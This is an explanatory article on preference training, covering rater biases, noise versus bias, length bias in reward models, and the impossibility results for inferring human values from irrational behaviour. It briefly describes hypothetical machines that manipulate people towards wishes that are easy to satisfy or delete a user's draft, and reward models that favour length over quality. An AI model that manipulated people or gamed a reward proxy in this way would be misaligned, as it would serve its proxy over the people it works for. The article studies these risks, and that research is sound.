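# Rater biases in preference data and the problem of human irrationality

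## What does preference training assume about the people who give the feedback?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model using people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it where nobody can write a rule for a good answer. There is no formula for a clear explanation or a kind reply, but most people who read two replies can say which they prefer. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, described RLHF as the central method for fine-tuning the leading language models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. Nathan Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, considers human judgements hard to replace even now, though he adds that outsiders do not know how the newest models mix them with judgements from other AI systems.

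The method took its present form in work on simulated robots and Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which clip came closer to accomplishing the task. The contractors typically answered in three to five seconds. With about an hour of these answers, the researchers trained a simulated robot to do a backflip, which they had no ready-made way to score.

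Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Contractors first wrote example answers for the model to imitate, and the work then went through three steps.

1. Raters compared answers. A rater is a person who judges a model's answers, usually by choosing the better of two; here some 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine breaks down into 36 pairs with a winner and a loser. The records of these choices are the preference data. Some developers ask how much better the winner is, on a scale of five or eight points, but Lambert notes that they commonly reduce the reply to a bare win or loss before training.
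2. The researchers trained a reward model on the choices. This is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score, which should come out higher for the answers that raters chose.
3. They then tuned the language model by reinforcement learning towards answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they had started with. In the vocabulary of the field the language model is now the policy, the rule by which an agent chooses what to do or say.

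Raters preferred answers from a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. But in the third step, no rater reads the answers as the model produces them. The reward model scores them instead, so any of the raters' habits it has learned along with their good judgement will affect what the language model learns to write.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which is related to RLHF but older, is the problem of inferring the reward a person is pursuing from the person's behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out early methods for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal. In IRL, the person demonstrates a task, such as parking a car or guiding a robot's arm, whereas a rater only has to recognise the better of two results. Christiano and colleagues preferred comparisons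 because people can often recognise behaviour that they could never perform, such as the gait of a robot with many joints and an inhuman shape.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) showed in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that one formula covers both comparisons and demonstrations. A rater chooses between two visible options, while a demonstrator chooses from all the things they could have done, which the machine has to guess. Despite this similarity, Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies his textbook, finds inverse reinforcement learning "oddly absent" from the practice of RLHF.

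### From choices to scores

The shared formula assumes Boltzmann rationality, which means that people choose better options more often and make random errors that become rarer as the difference in value grows. If r(A) is the reward, or score, of option A, the probability that a person picks A is exp(β r(A)) divided by the sum of the same expression over all available options. The rationality parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is 0, the person picks at random, and as β grows without limit, the probability of picking the best option approaches 1.

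Psychologists and economists had used this rule long before, and Jeon and colleagues give a justification for it. Suppose we know only how far a person's choices fall short of the best available reward on average. The probability distribution that fits this fact and assumes nothing else, called the maximum-entropy distribution, is the Boltzmann distribution. A larger average shortfall means a lower β.

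A rater faces only two options, which leaves two terms in the sum:

P(A over B) = exp(β r(A)) / (exp(β r(A)) + exp(β r(B)))

Dividing the top and the bottom by exp(β r(A)) gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of β(r(A) − r(B)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The probability that the rater chooses A depends on the scores only through their difference. With β set to 1, a difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 3 gives 95%. Equivalently, β(r(A) − r(B)) is the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) that the rater chooses A.

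This is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952 to turn paired comparisons into scores. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), derives it by assuming that each item has a hidden positive strength and beats a rival with a probability equal to its share of their combined strength. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score gives the formula above. Christiano and colleagues compare the model to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in points predicts how often one player will beat the other.

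Training a reward model means searching for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. For each pair, the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer the rater chose. If the model scores A 1 point higher than B, the penalty is 0.31 when the rater picks A and 1.31 when the rater picks B. Over many similar pairs, the average penalty is lowest when the predicted percentage of choices for A equals the observed percentage. Training therefore fits the raters' percentages regardless of the reasons for their choices.

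### What the formula takes for granted about raters

A developer who uses the Bradley–Terry model in this way assumes two things about people. The first is that a rater's choices reflect an underlying score for each answer, which stays the same while the rater works. The second is that departures from this score are random. Casper and colleagues include both assumptions in their outline of RLHF, in which a person has desires consistent with some reward function, and feedback depends on that person, the example and random noise. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, likewise observe that holding β fixed treats every departure from the score as uniform noise, which excludes systematic errors.

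The claim of a stable score draws on a 1947 proof by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern that a person whose preferences meet a few conditions behaves as if maximising the expected value of a single number. Two of the conditions are that the person can rank any two options, and that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Lambert argues in his lecture that almost none of the conditions hold in RLHF, because raters' preferences change during the work, depend on how the question is framed and combine many qualities into one verdict.

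The method can still work, because a formula can be false of every individual and still predict well. Lambert, in his own textbook, calls Bradley–Terry a useful approximation that often works. Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the choices of raters in the held-out group, against 72.4% for the raters they were trained on. Two raters from the training team agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so a single score predicted a new rater's choices almost as well as another rater's choices did. This doesn't show that what the raters have in common is a sense of quality, because the choices of raters who share a weakness can also be predicted from one another's.

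The claim about randomness is the weaker of the two. Christiano and colleagues already had to amend it, because the original formula predicts almost no mistakes when one option is much better than the other, whereas real people still sometimes press the wrong button. They assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which caps the probability of a correct choice at 95%. The amended formula still assumes that errors don't systematically favour one kind of answer. Casper and colleagues describe a case that breaks this assumption. Answers of type A are always worth 1 to a rater, and the rater always recognises this. Answers of type B are worth 10, but the rater recognises this only 40% of the time and otherwise judges them to be worth nothing. Raters will therefore choose A 60% of the time, and the reward model will rank A above B, even though the raters' own estimates of B average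 4.

### Why β has no value of its own

Suppose raters choose A over B 73% of the time. The log-odds are 1, so β(r(A) − r(B)) must equal 1. A score difference of 1 with β = 1 satisfies this. So does a difference of 10 with β = 0.1, which would describe careless raters and a large gap in quality, or a difference of 0.1 with β = 10, which would describe careful raters and a gap they can barely see. Collecting more pairs does not distinguish these cases, because multiplying every score by ten and dividing β by ten leaves every predicted percentage unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves the equivalent result for a model with bell-shaped errors, in which the scores and the spread of the errors can grow together without changing the predicted percentages.

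Developers conventionally set β, the parameter for raters' consistency, to 1, so the scores reflect both the difference in quality between answers and how consistently raters choose the better one. A score difference of 1 means that raters choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. On a subject where raters are careless, the same difference in quality produces a smaller difference in scores. The zero point is also arbitrary, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the differences unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the contractors' example answers averaged zero.

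The convention does little harm when equally reliable people give one kind of feedback, but it matters more when a developer pools several kinds. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that a robot that wrongly modeled its demonstrators as rational inferred their reward poorly, and that setting β too high is especially damaging. It also reports that a well-chosen β can approximate many systematic human errors, although other IRL researchers had shown that simple error models of this sort are inadequate. No choice of β can explain a consistent preference between two equally good answers, because when the difference in score is zero, the formula predicts 50% whatever the value of β.

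### Noise and bias

Errors that consistently lean in one direction (bias) affect a reward model very differently from errors that don't (noise).

Random labelling errors shrink the score differences that a reward model learns, but they usually leave the order of the answers intact. If raters would choose the better of two answers 73% of the time, but one label in five flips at random because of misclicks or inattention, the better answer keeps 80% of its 73 wins per hundred comparisons and gains 20% of the other answer's 27. It then wins about 64% of the time, and the learned score difference falls from 1 to about 0.57. The order stays the same for any pair as long as fewer than half the labels flip. More data brings the estimate closer to 64%, and a developer who knows the flip rate can recover the original 73% by subtracting 0.2 from 0.638 and dividing by 0.6. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to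 Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same correction for direct preference optimisation, a method related to RLHF that tunes the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, and puts most real flip rates between 5% and 20%.

Experiments confirm this tolerance. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward models trained with a quarter of their labels randomised still picked the better answer about 80% of the time on RewardBench, a standard test, close to their accuracy with clean labels. With three quarters randomised, their accuracy was 72%. It fell to 53%, roughly the level of guessing, only when every label was random.

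If raters favour the longer of two equally good answers by 0.5 in log-odds, the longer answer wins about 62% of the time. With a hundred comparisons, the developer can estimate that rate only as somewhere between 53% and 72%. With ten thousand, the range narrows to between 61% and 63%. As the data grow, the reward model's estimate of the difference in quality converges on 0.5, although the true difference is zero. If the shorter answer is better by 0.3, the same bias still makes the longer one win 55% of the time, so the reward model learns to rank the worse answer higher.

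Measuring how often raters agree, the usual check on labels, does little to reveal a bias they share. Two unbiased raters judging the equally good pair agree half the time by chance. If both have the bias towards length, they agree 53% of the time. Random flips instead lower agreement, from about 61% to 54% on the 73% pair. A developer who discards raters for disagreeing with the rest may therefore reduce the noise without removing the shared bias.

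A bias can distort the reward model even if only some raters have it. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) work through a hypothetical case in which a fifth of the labels come from raters whose choices have shifted by 15 percentage points. The overall preference moves from 50% to 53%, and the reward model learns a score difference of about 0.12 where there should be none. That is small for a single pair, but it recurs in every pair of the same kind, and later training can increase it. Random errors average out quickly only if raters make them independently. The paper calculates that if a thousand raters work in groups of 200, and errors within a group have a correlation of 0.1, their labels carry about as much information as those of 48 independent people. Nobody has measured that correlation among RLHF raters, so the figure only shows what could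 happen.

A developer cannot tell from the choices alone whether raters are biased or the answers they prefer are better. If raters choose the longer answer 62% of the time, the two answers may be equally good and the raters biased towards length by 0.5, or the longer answer may be better by 0.5 and the raters unbiased. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves a general version of this. In its model, raters can have limited attention and default biases, and for any proposed set of scores, some set of biases reproduces the recorded choices exactly. Using a bigger reward model or a larger sample of the same comparisons therefore cannot separate bias from a real difference in quality. That requires information from outside the comparisons, such as an independent check of which answers are correct.

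This difficulty arises in practice when raters prefer answers that are longer, sound confident, or agree with or flatter them, and when their judgements shift because they are tired or have no settled opinion.

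## Why was human irrationality a hard problem for inverse reinforcement learning?

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* assumed that demonstrators, the people whose behaviour a machine observes, act perfectly. Even if they do, more than one reward always fits their behaviour. For example, a reward of zero for everything fits any demonstrator, because it makes all behaviour equally good.

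The ambiguity is harmless for some purposes. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gave an algorithm that may never recover the expert's reward but still performs almost as well as the expert under that unknown reward. This is enough for a robot that only has to park as well as its teacher, but a machine meant to outperform its teacher, or to act in situations where the teacher has never acted, needs the reward itself.

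Real teachers also make mistakes, and a single wrong turn can contradict the assumption that they behave optimally. In 2008 Brian Ziebart and colleagues replaced that assumption with Boltzmann rationality, applied to whole courses of action. Their method can treat an occasional detour as a random error and still infer the teacher's reward function.

Errors that recur are more damaging because they can look like preferences. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. A model that assumes optimal choices would infer that this person prefers to smoke. Suppose the person abstains on 5 days out of 100. Boltzmann rationality with β set to 1 then assigns smoking a utility 2.9 higher than abstaining, the natural logarithm of the 19 to 1 odds, and treats the five days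 when the person did what they wanted as errors. Another hundred days of the same behaviour would only confirm the estimate. The model would also predict the person's behaviour well, but Evans and colleagues point out that good predictions do not show that a model has identified what a person values.

Missed deadlines pose the same problem. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Most people would say that the student underestimated the work. A model that assumes noisy rationality cannot distinguish this from the opposite explanation, that the student overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later. Assuming the wrong specific bias can be even worse. A machine that attributes the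 behaviour to a craving for immediate rewards may infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a machine could not work out both a person's wishes and their mistakes, however much it observed. They assume the machine knows everything it could learn from observation: how the environment works, and what the person would do in every situation, which is called the person's policy, π.

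They describe a person as a pair, (p, R). The reward R represents what the person wants by giving every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner p maps that reward to the person's behaviour, π, so p(R) = π, and it contains all the person's foresight, ignorance and bias. The machine observes only π and has to recover both p and R, which is like solving one equation for two unknowns.

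The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward. It also cannot rule out any planner that can produce π, since each such planner does so for some reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann single out three of the pairs that fit and call them degenerate. The table lists them alongside the explanation most people would give for the smoker's behavior.

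| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies about the smoker |
|---|---|---|
| Gives in to cravings | Higher for quitting than for smoking | Wants to quit and fails |
| Indifferent: returns the observed behaviour whatever the reward | Zero for everything | Wants nothing, and smokes anyway |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do |
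| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Wants to avoid every one of their own actions and fails every time |

All four pairs predict the same cigarettes on the same days. They disagree completely about how a machine should help.

This ambiguity differs from those that IRL researchers already knew. Doubling a reward does no harm, because the order of the options stays the same. The machine can resolve other ambiguities if it can watch an optimal demonstrator in enough different environments. When the demonstrator may be irrational, watching more environments need not help, because a planner can fit the behaviour in all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the result to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. They also explain that to calculate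 how likely some behaviour is under a given reward, the machine must average over all the planners the person might have, weighted by their plausibility, and it cannot learn those weights from the behaviour.

Regret measures how badly a machine does when it acts on the wrong reward. It is the difference between what the best policy would have earned under the true reward and what the machine's policy earns. Armstrong and Mindermann use a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for machines that receive a corrupted reward signal. The bound is that, whatever policy the machine follows, there is some reward for which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

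A small example shows where the half comes from. Suppose the best policy under R earns 10 and the worst earns −10, so the largest regret is 20. A machine whose policy earns x has a regret of 10 − x. If the true reward is instead −R, every total changes sign, so the best policy still earns 10, but the machine earns −x and its regret is 10 + x. The two regrets add up to 20 whatever x is, so at least one is 10 or more, which is half the largest regret. The machine cannot exclude either reward, since each fits the behaviour under some planner. The bound covers only the worst case and does not show how probable that case is.

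### Why simple explanations are no better

Scientists often face similar ambiguities. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of points on a graph, and people choose among them by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that a machine also fails to resolve the ambiguity if it chooses the simplest pair of planner and reward.

They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of an object. Their argument has three steps.

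1. Any program that produces a planner and a reward can produce the policy with one further instruction, which applies the planner to the reward. So no pair that fits the behaviour can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. A program that produces the policy needs only a few more lines to produce a degenerate pair. For the indifferent planner, the extra lines amount to "ignore the reward and return π". For the greedy planner, they give a reward of 1 when an action matches π and 0 when it does not. The degenerate pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit.
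3. A pair that people would consider reasonable contains information that is missing from the behaviour, because it must specify which actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is. It is therefore more complex than the degenerate pairs, and a preference for simplicity counts against it.

The evidence cited for the third step is an experiment on anchoring, the influence of an irrelevant number on a later judgement. The last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable planner therefore has to specify the size of the effect for each person and product, not just a general tendency to anchor.

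People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. In a 1984 study, American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In a 1974 experiment on the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choices between gambles, participants disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. How someone divides behaviour into wishes and mistakes therefore depends partly on their culture and the arguments they have heard.

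Even if a machine found the reasonable pair of planner and reward, a simplicity rule would give it almost no grounds for choosing between the person's values and their opposite. Reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back produces identical behaviour, and the two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of the program.

Other definitions of simplicity do not solve the problem. If a program's running time counts along with its length, the indifferent planner is still about as simple as before. Limiting only the reward's complexity allows a reward of zero, and limiting only the planner's complexity allows the greedy planner. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but a machine could still explain half of a person's life with the indifferent planner and the other half with the greedy one.

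### The limits of the theorem

The result about simplicity depends on the language the programs are written in. Someone could invent a language in which the single character "0" stands for the correct planner and reward, which would make the correct pair the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such cases by requiring a "reasonable" language, in which a few basic operations have short programs: applying a planner to a reward, turning a policy into a reward that matches it, and reversing the signs of a pair. Ordinary programming languages seem to meet this requirement. But there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, and two languages can differ by an arbitrarily large constant in the length they assign to the same object.

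Given a reasonable language, the first two steps amount to a proof, but Armstrong and Mindermann present the third as a conjecture, supported by qualitative arguments and the long record of failed attempts. Proving it would require a formal definition of "reasonable" values, which they note would probably solve the original problem. A short recipe for getting from behaviour to values would refute the conjecture, but it would not affect the argument about opposite signs, which holds for any pair.

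The theorem also covers only behaviour. The paper gives the example of Alice playing poker against Bob, who is betting very confidently. Alice has a very strong hand and calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. In this hand the two rewards are exact opposites, yet both lead her to call. If we could look inside her head and see whether she reasoned from the cards or from Bob's manner, we could tell which reward she had. But we would first have to know what her brain states represent, which is itself a hard problem.

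Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a machine needs normative assumptions, which are premises about what counts as a person's value and what counts as a mistake. Behaviour alone cannot supply them. The theorem applies to human observers too, yet people judge one another's wishes and errors every day and often agree, so they must already share many of these assumptions. The hope is that, given a small set of them, the rest could be learned from data.

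The choice of assumptions matters most when the machine can influence the person it is learning from. Suppose a manipulative advertisement leads someone to buy a product. The purchase fits a planner and reward that describe a rational buyer who wants the product, but it also fits a pair that describes a buyer whose wishes are unchanged and whose judgement the advertisement has overridden. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a machine that gives even a small probability to the first kind of explanation can gain, by its own calculation, from pushing people towards wishes that are easy to satisfy.

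### The easy goal inference problem

Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 work on the simulated backflip, reached a similar conclusion two years earlier in an essay on what he called the easy goal inference problem. He imagines a machine with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The machine must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He called the problem easy because no real machine will ever have so much to work with, but he still considered it wide open.

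Such a table would include everything the person would say if asked about their wishes. Those answers would not settle what the person wants, because answering a question is also behaviour, and people can be wrong about themselves or reply out of politeness. A machine that gives more weight to the smoker's words than to the smoker's purchases assumes that the words are less prone to error.

Improving a model of a person in the usual way, by making its predictions more accurate, leads only to imitation, because a perfect model reproduces the person's mistakes along with everything else. To do better than the person, a machine needs a way to identify which parts of the behaviour to discard. The model of human error provides this, so Christiano calls it "the main affair".

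A machine that shops for a smoker could model the smoker as someone who enjoys smoking and usually acts on it, or as someone who wants to quit and usually fails. If both models give a 95% chance of a cigarette tomorrow, no record of past or future smoking will favour one over the other. Yet the machine should buy cigarettes under the first model and not under the second.

Christiano accepts that simple error models work in narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, where people behave almost rationally. He doubts these models would work for designing a city or running a company. He also doesn't expect a description of human imperfections to be easier to write than a complete description of human behaviour. If researchers asked what the brain is optimising, the most likely principled answer would be reproductive success, which is not what they want to learn. Cognitive scientists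 might also find that the question has no well-defined answer.

A reader of Christiano's essay suggested avoiding the problem by having the machine protect a person's ability to choose, instead of guessing, when their preference is unclear. This might limit the damage from a wrong guess. But putting freedom of choice ahead of getting what one wants is also a normative assumption, and the table of behaviour doesn't contain it.

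### Assuming particular errors

One response to these difficulties is to decide in advance which errors people make and write them into the model. Evans and colleagues did this for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. A person who discounts hyperbolically divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. With k = 1, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. If the choice is between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days, the values are about 3.2 and 3.4, so the person plans to wait for the $110 but takes the $100 when day 30 comes.

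The researchers studied this in a simple grid of streets with several places to eat. A simulated person called Alice prefers the vegetarian café to the doughnut shop. She sets off for the café by the shortest path, which passes the doughnut shop, but when she gets close to the shop, she goes in. The paper calls her "naive" because she did not foresee the temptation. Beth has similar tastes but is "sophisticated". She knows she would give in, so she takes a longer route to avoid the shop.

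Given one of these walks, the researchers' program calculates the probability of many combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience and random error. From Alice's walk it infers either that her choices are very noisy or that she is naive and likes the café somewhat better. In the second case, she likes the café enough to set out for it but not enough to avoid stopping on the way. In another test, the program received three walks, two ending at a doughnut shop and one at the café, and gave a probability of 59% that the person preferred the café. A model without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts and attributed the café visit to noise.

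Evans and colleagues then compared the program's conclusions with those of human observers. In one experiment, 120 people rated explanations of a single walk after learning that the walker had accurate information and had gone to the café before. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the walker yielded to temptation or avoided it. When 71 people without this background wrote their own explanations, the three most plausible kinds were the same for the program and the people, although mistaken beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation. Of 50 people who saw the three walks, 54% inferred a preference for the café. This is close to the program's 59%, but the margin of error is 7 percentage points, so the observers may have been evenly split.

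Evans and colleagues had to assume the exact form of each error and the range of values it could take. They also used human judgement as the standard of correctness, because there was no other record of what the walkers wanted. People have a lot of practice at judging such familiar cases, but if observers share a mistaken idea of why others act as they do, a program that matches their judgements will reproduce the mistake. The researchers name the search for a different standard as a priority for later work.

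People also make errors because planning is hard. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, by Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, models people who look only a limited number of steps ahead, act on the partial plan, and then plan again. In one of its puzzles, a player who wants a blue gem needs two keys from the far side of the maze, but uses up the only key at hand to get closer to the gem and becomes stuck. A method based on the assumption that every goal is within reach has trouble explaining this. Their program could still infer that the player wanted the blue gem, because someone with limited foresight might make that mistake. It outperformed methods based on standard IRL, and its inferences were closer to those of human observers. It needed a list of possible goals and a detailed account of how people search for plans.

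### Learning the errors from data

Shah and colleagues tested learning the planner from data instead of assuming one. This is impossible without any assumptions, so they looked for weak ones. The first was that a demonstrator plans in the same way in similar tasks. This assumption alone can't determine the sign of the reward, because someone who perfectly maximizes a reward behaves exactly like someone who perfectly minimizes its negative. They therefore added one of two further assumptions. In one version, the algorithm was given the demonstrator's true reward in some of the tasks and could learn the planner from those. In the other, they assumed that the demonstrator was close to optimal, so they started with an optimal planner and adjusted it to fit the behaviour.

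The planner was a neural network designed to imitate the step-by-step calculation of the value of each position on a map. The researchers simulated 12 kinds of demonstrator on 14-by-14 grids. Some were optimal and others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation, and each kind also came in a version with random errors. The machine inferred the rewards from 8,000 demonstrations. The researchers then calculated what share of the maximum possible reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred reward.

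Averaged over all the demonstrators, the result was 67% when the machine assumed optimal behaviour and 80% when it assumed Boltzmann rationality. It was 90% when the machine learned the planner from tasks with known rewards, and 86% when it started from an optimal planner. When the machine learned the planner and the reward together, without known rewards or an optimal planner to start from, the result was 3%.

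The same experiment illustrates Christiano's point about predictive accuracy. Shah and colleagues also measured how well each method predicted the demonstrators' actions on new grids with the same rewards but moved walls. For an optimal demonstrator, the method that learned everything from scratch predicted 72% of the actions correctly, even though its inferred rewards were almost worthless. The method that started from an optimal planner predicted 64%. The pattern was the same for the short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident demonstrators.

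Shah and colleagues were nevertheless cautious about learned planners. With an optimal demonstrator, an exact planner recovered a reward worth 98% of the maximum, whereas the learned planners reached 86% to 89%. They concluded that the loss from using an approximate neural network was much larger than the gain from learning the biases. That comparison favours the exact planner, because the optimal demonstrator is the only one whose behaviour it models correctly. Across all 12 kinds of demonstrator, the exact planner averaged 72%, less than either learned planner, and with some of the noisy demonstrators it fell to 9%. The more serious limitation is that every demonstrator was simulated. Real people may not plan in the same way from one task to the next, and somebody would have to determine a person's true reward in the practice tasks before a machine could be given it.

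### When mistakes reveal more than good choices

If a machine does know how a person errs, the errors can help it learn what the person wants. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found that, contrary to their expectation, perfectly rational demonstrators often weren't the easiest to learn from. A perfectly rational person who prefers tea to coffee chooses tea every time, whether the preference is slight or strong. A Boltzmann-rational person occasionally chooses coffee, but less often when the preference is stronger. If the machine knows β, it can calculate the strength of the preference from how often the person chooses coffee.

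To study this, Chan and colleagues started with the equation an ideal planner uses to value a situation, which adds the immediate reward of the best action to the discounted value of whatever follows. They altered one part at a time to simulate irrational people. Changing the probabilities of future events produced optimists, pessimists and people with an illusion of control. Changing the discount produced short-sighted people, and changing the rewards produced people who mind losses more than they enjoy gains. The simulated people acted in 20 small random environments, each with 64 possible rewards, and an algorithm calculated the probability of each reward from their behaviour. With 30 observed steps, every type of irrationality except loss aversion had at least one setting that revealed more about the reward than rational behaviour did.

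A driving simulation shows how short-sighted planning can make a driver's reward easier to infer. The driver had one of four possible rewards, which differed in how much the driver cared about speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars in much the same way under all four. A driver who planned only three steps ahead also merged when speed mattered little, but went off the road to overtake when it mattered a lot. The machine typically gave the true reward a probability of about 25% after watching the far-sighted driver, the same as guessing, and about 50% after watching the short-sighted one.

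The benefit disappears if the machine has the wrong model. When it treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational, its estimates after observing them could be worse than its initial guess. An approximate model often helped. The machine usually did better than it did by assuming random errors when it was given the type of bias but not its strength, or when it modelled a person as short-sighted but got the form of short-sightedness wrong.

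Chan and colleagues chose to simulate people because testing the method on real people would require knowing their true rewards. The researchers could learn those rewards only by interpreting what people did or said, which requires assumptions about their biases. If those assumptions were wrong, the test would not reveal it, a problem similar to the one in the theorem. The researchers suggest that learning models of irrationality is probably easier than making people rational. They may be right, but their results show what a machine can do with such a model and leave open how it could learn one from behaviour.

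### How accurate must the model be?

No model of human behaviour will be perfect, so it matters whether a small error in the model can make the inferred reward badly wrong. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proved that it can when actions vary continuously, as the angle of a steering wheel does. For any model and any set of observations, there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close to the model as one likes but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. The construction is artificial, however, because it changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions the machine observed, and not at almost identical ones.

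They also proved that a better model of the person guarantees a tighter limit on the error in the inferred reward, provided that both the person and the model satisfy a condition called log-concavity. Roughly, this means that making an option more rewarding never turns a person away from it. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because the chocolate has improved. Under this condition, the expected squared error is at most a constant multiple of the difference between the model and the person's behaviour. The paper gives a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails, and warns that anyone who relies on the guarantee in such a case could make a catastrophic mistake without noticing.

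Hong and colleagues then had ten people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, then tested how accurately a machine could infer the pad's location from this behaviour. A machine that assumed near-optimal piloting made large errors. The errors shrank as the researchers blended more of the real human behaviour into the machine's model of the players, and a small inaccuracy in that model never caused a sudden large error in the inferred location.

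This result is compatible with the poor estimates that Chan and colleagues obtained, because mistaking a short-sighted person for a noisy one is a large error in the model. But Hong and colleagues assume that the data, correctly interpreted, determine a single reward. They treat whether this is true as a separate question, and Armstrong and Mindermann show that it is false when the planner is unknown. The guarantee also depends on the model's accuracy at the person's true reward, so nobody can check from behaviour alone how accurate a model is. The researchers could check in Lunar Lander because they had placed the landing pad themselves.

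## Do raters prefer longer answers because they are better or because they are longer?

In public preference data, the longer of two answers wins somewhat more than half the time. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how often always picking the longer answer would match the recorded choice. It matched 55.7% of the time in WebGPT, where raters compared long answers to general questions, and 59.6% of the time in Stack, which ranks answers from technical forums by upvotes. It matched 63.1% of the time in RLCD, but nobody judged those conversations, because the dataset's makers used different prompts to have a model write a better and a worse reply.

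The 55.7% figure for the raters' own choices in WebGPT corresponds to a log-odds difference of 0.23, about half the bias of 0.5 in the earlier hypothetical example. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) examined 14 widely used preference datasets and found that the chosen answers were generally longer, though a model had supplied the labels in some of them. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) described the length bias in human preferences as "consistent but modest" and reported that length alone could not separate chosen answers from rejected ones.

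### Length in reward models

Reward models' scores have often tracked length more closely than raters' choices did. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on a dataset of human choices from Anthropic and found correlations of 0.18 to 0.39 between an answer's score and its length, depending on the language model they started from. Singhal and colleagues measured the same correlation across eight answers to each prompt and found averages of 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. Length could therefore account for about half the variation in the WebGPT scores. The WebGPT reward model agreed with the recorded choice on 61.5% of pairs, only about 6 percentage points more than always picking the longer answer would.

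To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked how reward models scored each pair of answers during training. For most pairs, the two scores stayed close. When a model scored one answer much higher, that answer was usually the longer one, even in most of the cases where the raters had chosen the other. Length was an easy pattern for the models to learn, and they learned few others as firmly.

The researchers then used these reward models for RLHF. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words) on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. Scores rose too, but when the researchers compared answers of similar length from before and after training, 2% of the rise remained on WebGPT, 53% on Stack and 27% on RLCD.

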